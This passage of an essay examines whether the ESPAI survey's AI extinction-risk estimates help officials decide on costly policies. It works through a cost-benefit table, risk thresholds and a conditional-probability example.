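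Grace is right that decisions about expensive policies involve guesses. But an official may need to guess the effect of the policy more than the size of the risk, and ESPAI's figure for the probability of extinction doesn't help her estimate that effect.

### Whether 2% and 17% call for the same policy

One reader of Hanania's article argues that the spread of estimates matters less than it seems, because the right response to either a 2% or a 17% chance of extinction is to try to reduce it by several orders of magnitude. If so, the survey could be wrong by a factor of eight without changing what people should do.

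The table uses the official's valuation of $8,000 trillion and two invented policies to test this. It shows the most each policy would be worth at three levels of risk.

| Probability of extinction | Research programme that removes 1% of the risk (cost: $10 billion) | Pause that removes 10% of the risk (cost: $50 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| 2% | $1.6 trillion | $16 trillion |
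| 17% | $13.6 trillion | $136 trillion |

The reader is right about the research programme, which is worth far more than it costs at both 2% and 17%. But the pause is worth its cost only at 17%, so the claim holds for cheap policies but not for very expensive ones, which people argue about most. At 0.01%, even the research programme is not quite worth the money, so it matters a great deal whether the survey is wrong by a factor of eight or a thousand.

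If the official counted all the people who might live in the future, the possible loss could be so large that both policies would look worthwhile at almost any probability, and the survey would hardly affect the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward justifies believing in God.

Rules with fixed thresholds can also treat a 17% risk differently from a 2% risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", which would normally make mitigation mandatory. A five-year risk of 17% would exceed that threshold, unlike one of 2%. But if the 17% were spread evenly over a century, the risk in any five years would be about 0.9%, well below the threshold. Respondents to ESPAI's general question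 give no dates for the catastrophe, so an official can't tell whether their answers exceed the threshold.

A cost-benefit calculation also requires something that even a perfectly accurate 10% would not supply. Another reader of Hanania's article points out that some people who give low estimates may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% with strict regulation and 42% without it, and thinks strict regulation is 80% likely. Her overall estimate is

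0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 42% = 10%

A colleague who thinks the risk is 10% with or without regulation would give the same answer. An official who sees only their answers can't tell that the first researcher, unlike her colleague, thinks regulation cuts the risk by 40 percentage points.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now prefers not to give a single figure for a related reason. In NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he says that talk of a 10% chance makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when the risk could be very low or much higher depending on what companies and governments do. He sells AI, so he benefits if people believe that the right choices make it safe. But an official deciding whether to regulate needs two probabilities, one with the regulation and one without. AI Impacts could ask each respondent for both.
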